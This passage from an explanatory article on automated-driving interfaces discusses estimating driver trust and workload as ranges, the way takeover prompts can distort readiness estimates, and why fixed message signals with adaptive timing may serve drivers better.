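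A car can also track how uncertain its estimates of the driver are. *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2026) estimated the trust, perceived risk and workload of 20 simulator drivers as ranges instead of single values. These ranges predicted drivers' use of the automation 15 to 60 seconds ahead better than a standard method based on probabilities did. The system didn't choose messages, but a car could use ranges to do so. If the chance that the driver doesn't know about the queue lies between 50% and 90%, speaking is the right choice across the whole range. If it lies between 20% and 90%, the right choice is unclear, and the car should do whatever it normally does.

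The car's messages can also distort its estimates of the driver's readiness. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* gives the example of a car that asks its driver to pause a film and look at some roadworks. The driver glances up and says, "I'm ready." The glance may mean the driver understands the scene, or only that they did as the car asked. Software that learned from drivers who looked up without being asked could easily mistake this for readiness. Sun and colleagues saw a possible sign of the same problem. Their model's estimates matched eye-tracking data about equally well across traffic conditions and tasks, but the match varied more with the type of takeover request. The differences weren't statistically significant.

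Stored information goes out of date too. A profile may record that a driver likes few messages, but it can't show whether the driver is awake today. After a software update, the car may drive itself through fog where it used to hand control to the driver, and both the driver's expectations and the car's record of them will be wrong.

### Why predictable messages may be better

Drivers can learn what a message means only if the car uses it consistently, and the same is true of silence. If a car always announces queues that the driver can't see, its silence suggests that the road ahead is clear. If it announces some and skips others because the driver's pupils are wide, the driver can't tell whether the car is silent because the message was unnecessary or because it missed the queue. Messages that depend on hidden measurements could seem as random as the alarms that made the drivers in Lees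 and Lee's study respond less well to real hazards.

Changing the messages often may affect people in ways the software doesn't predict. Akash and colleagues built their model from missions in which the level of detail stayed the same, but the adaptive software sometimes changed it from one building to the next. They acknowledge that the model doesn't account for how people react to such changes.

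Varying the wording can also change what drivers believe they are allowed to do. "Please look ahead" and "You can continue reading" give the driver different responsibilities, and a language model that rephrases a message could make it unclear which responsibility applies. A fixed sentence that engineers have tested on drivers avoids this.

The measured gains from adapting to the driver are also fairly small so far, both for Liang and colleagues' time budgets and for Semmens and colleagues' program that picks good moments to speak. Drivers might get used to an adaptive car too, but none of the experiments described here compared one with a predictable car over months of driving.

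Adaptation is most useful for the timing of takeover requests, because drivers' response times vary so much. A driver doesn't need to know that a request came 10 seconds ahead instead of 8, as long as it looks, sounds and feels the same. It therefore makes sense to keep the signals fixed and adapt mostly the timing.

| Part of the message | Fixed | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover request | Sound, vibration, symbol and wording | How early it comes |
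| Reason for a slowdown | The rule for when to speak | The amount of detail, if the driver changes the setting |
| Non-urgent message | The order of priority | How long it waits, up to a time limit |
| Explanation after a takeover | The wording for each cause | Whether the car still gives it, once the driver has heard it several times |

Between trips, the car could make changes such as dropping an explanation, and announce them before the next trip starts, when the driver has time to listen.
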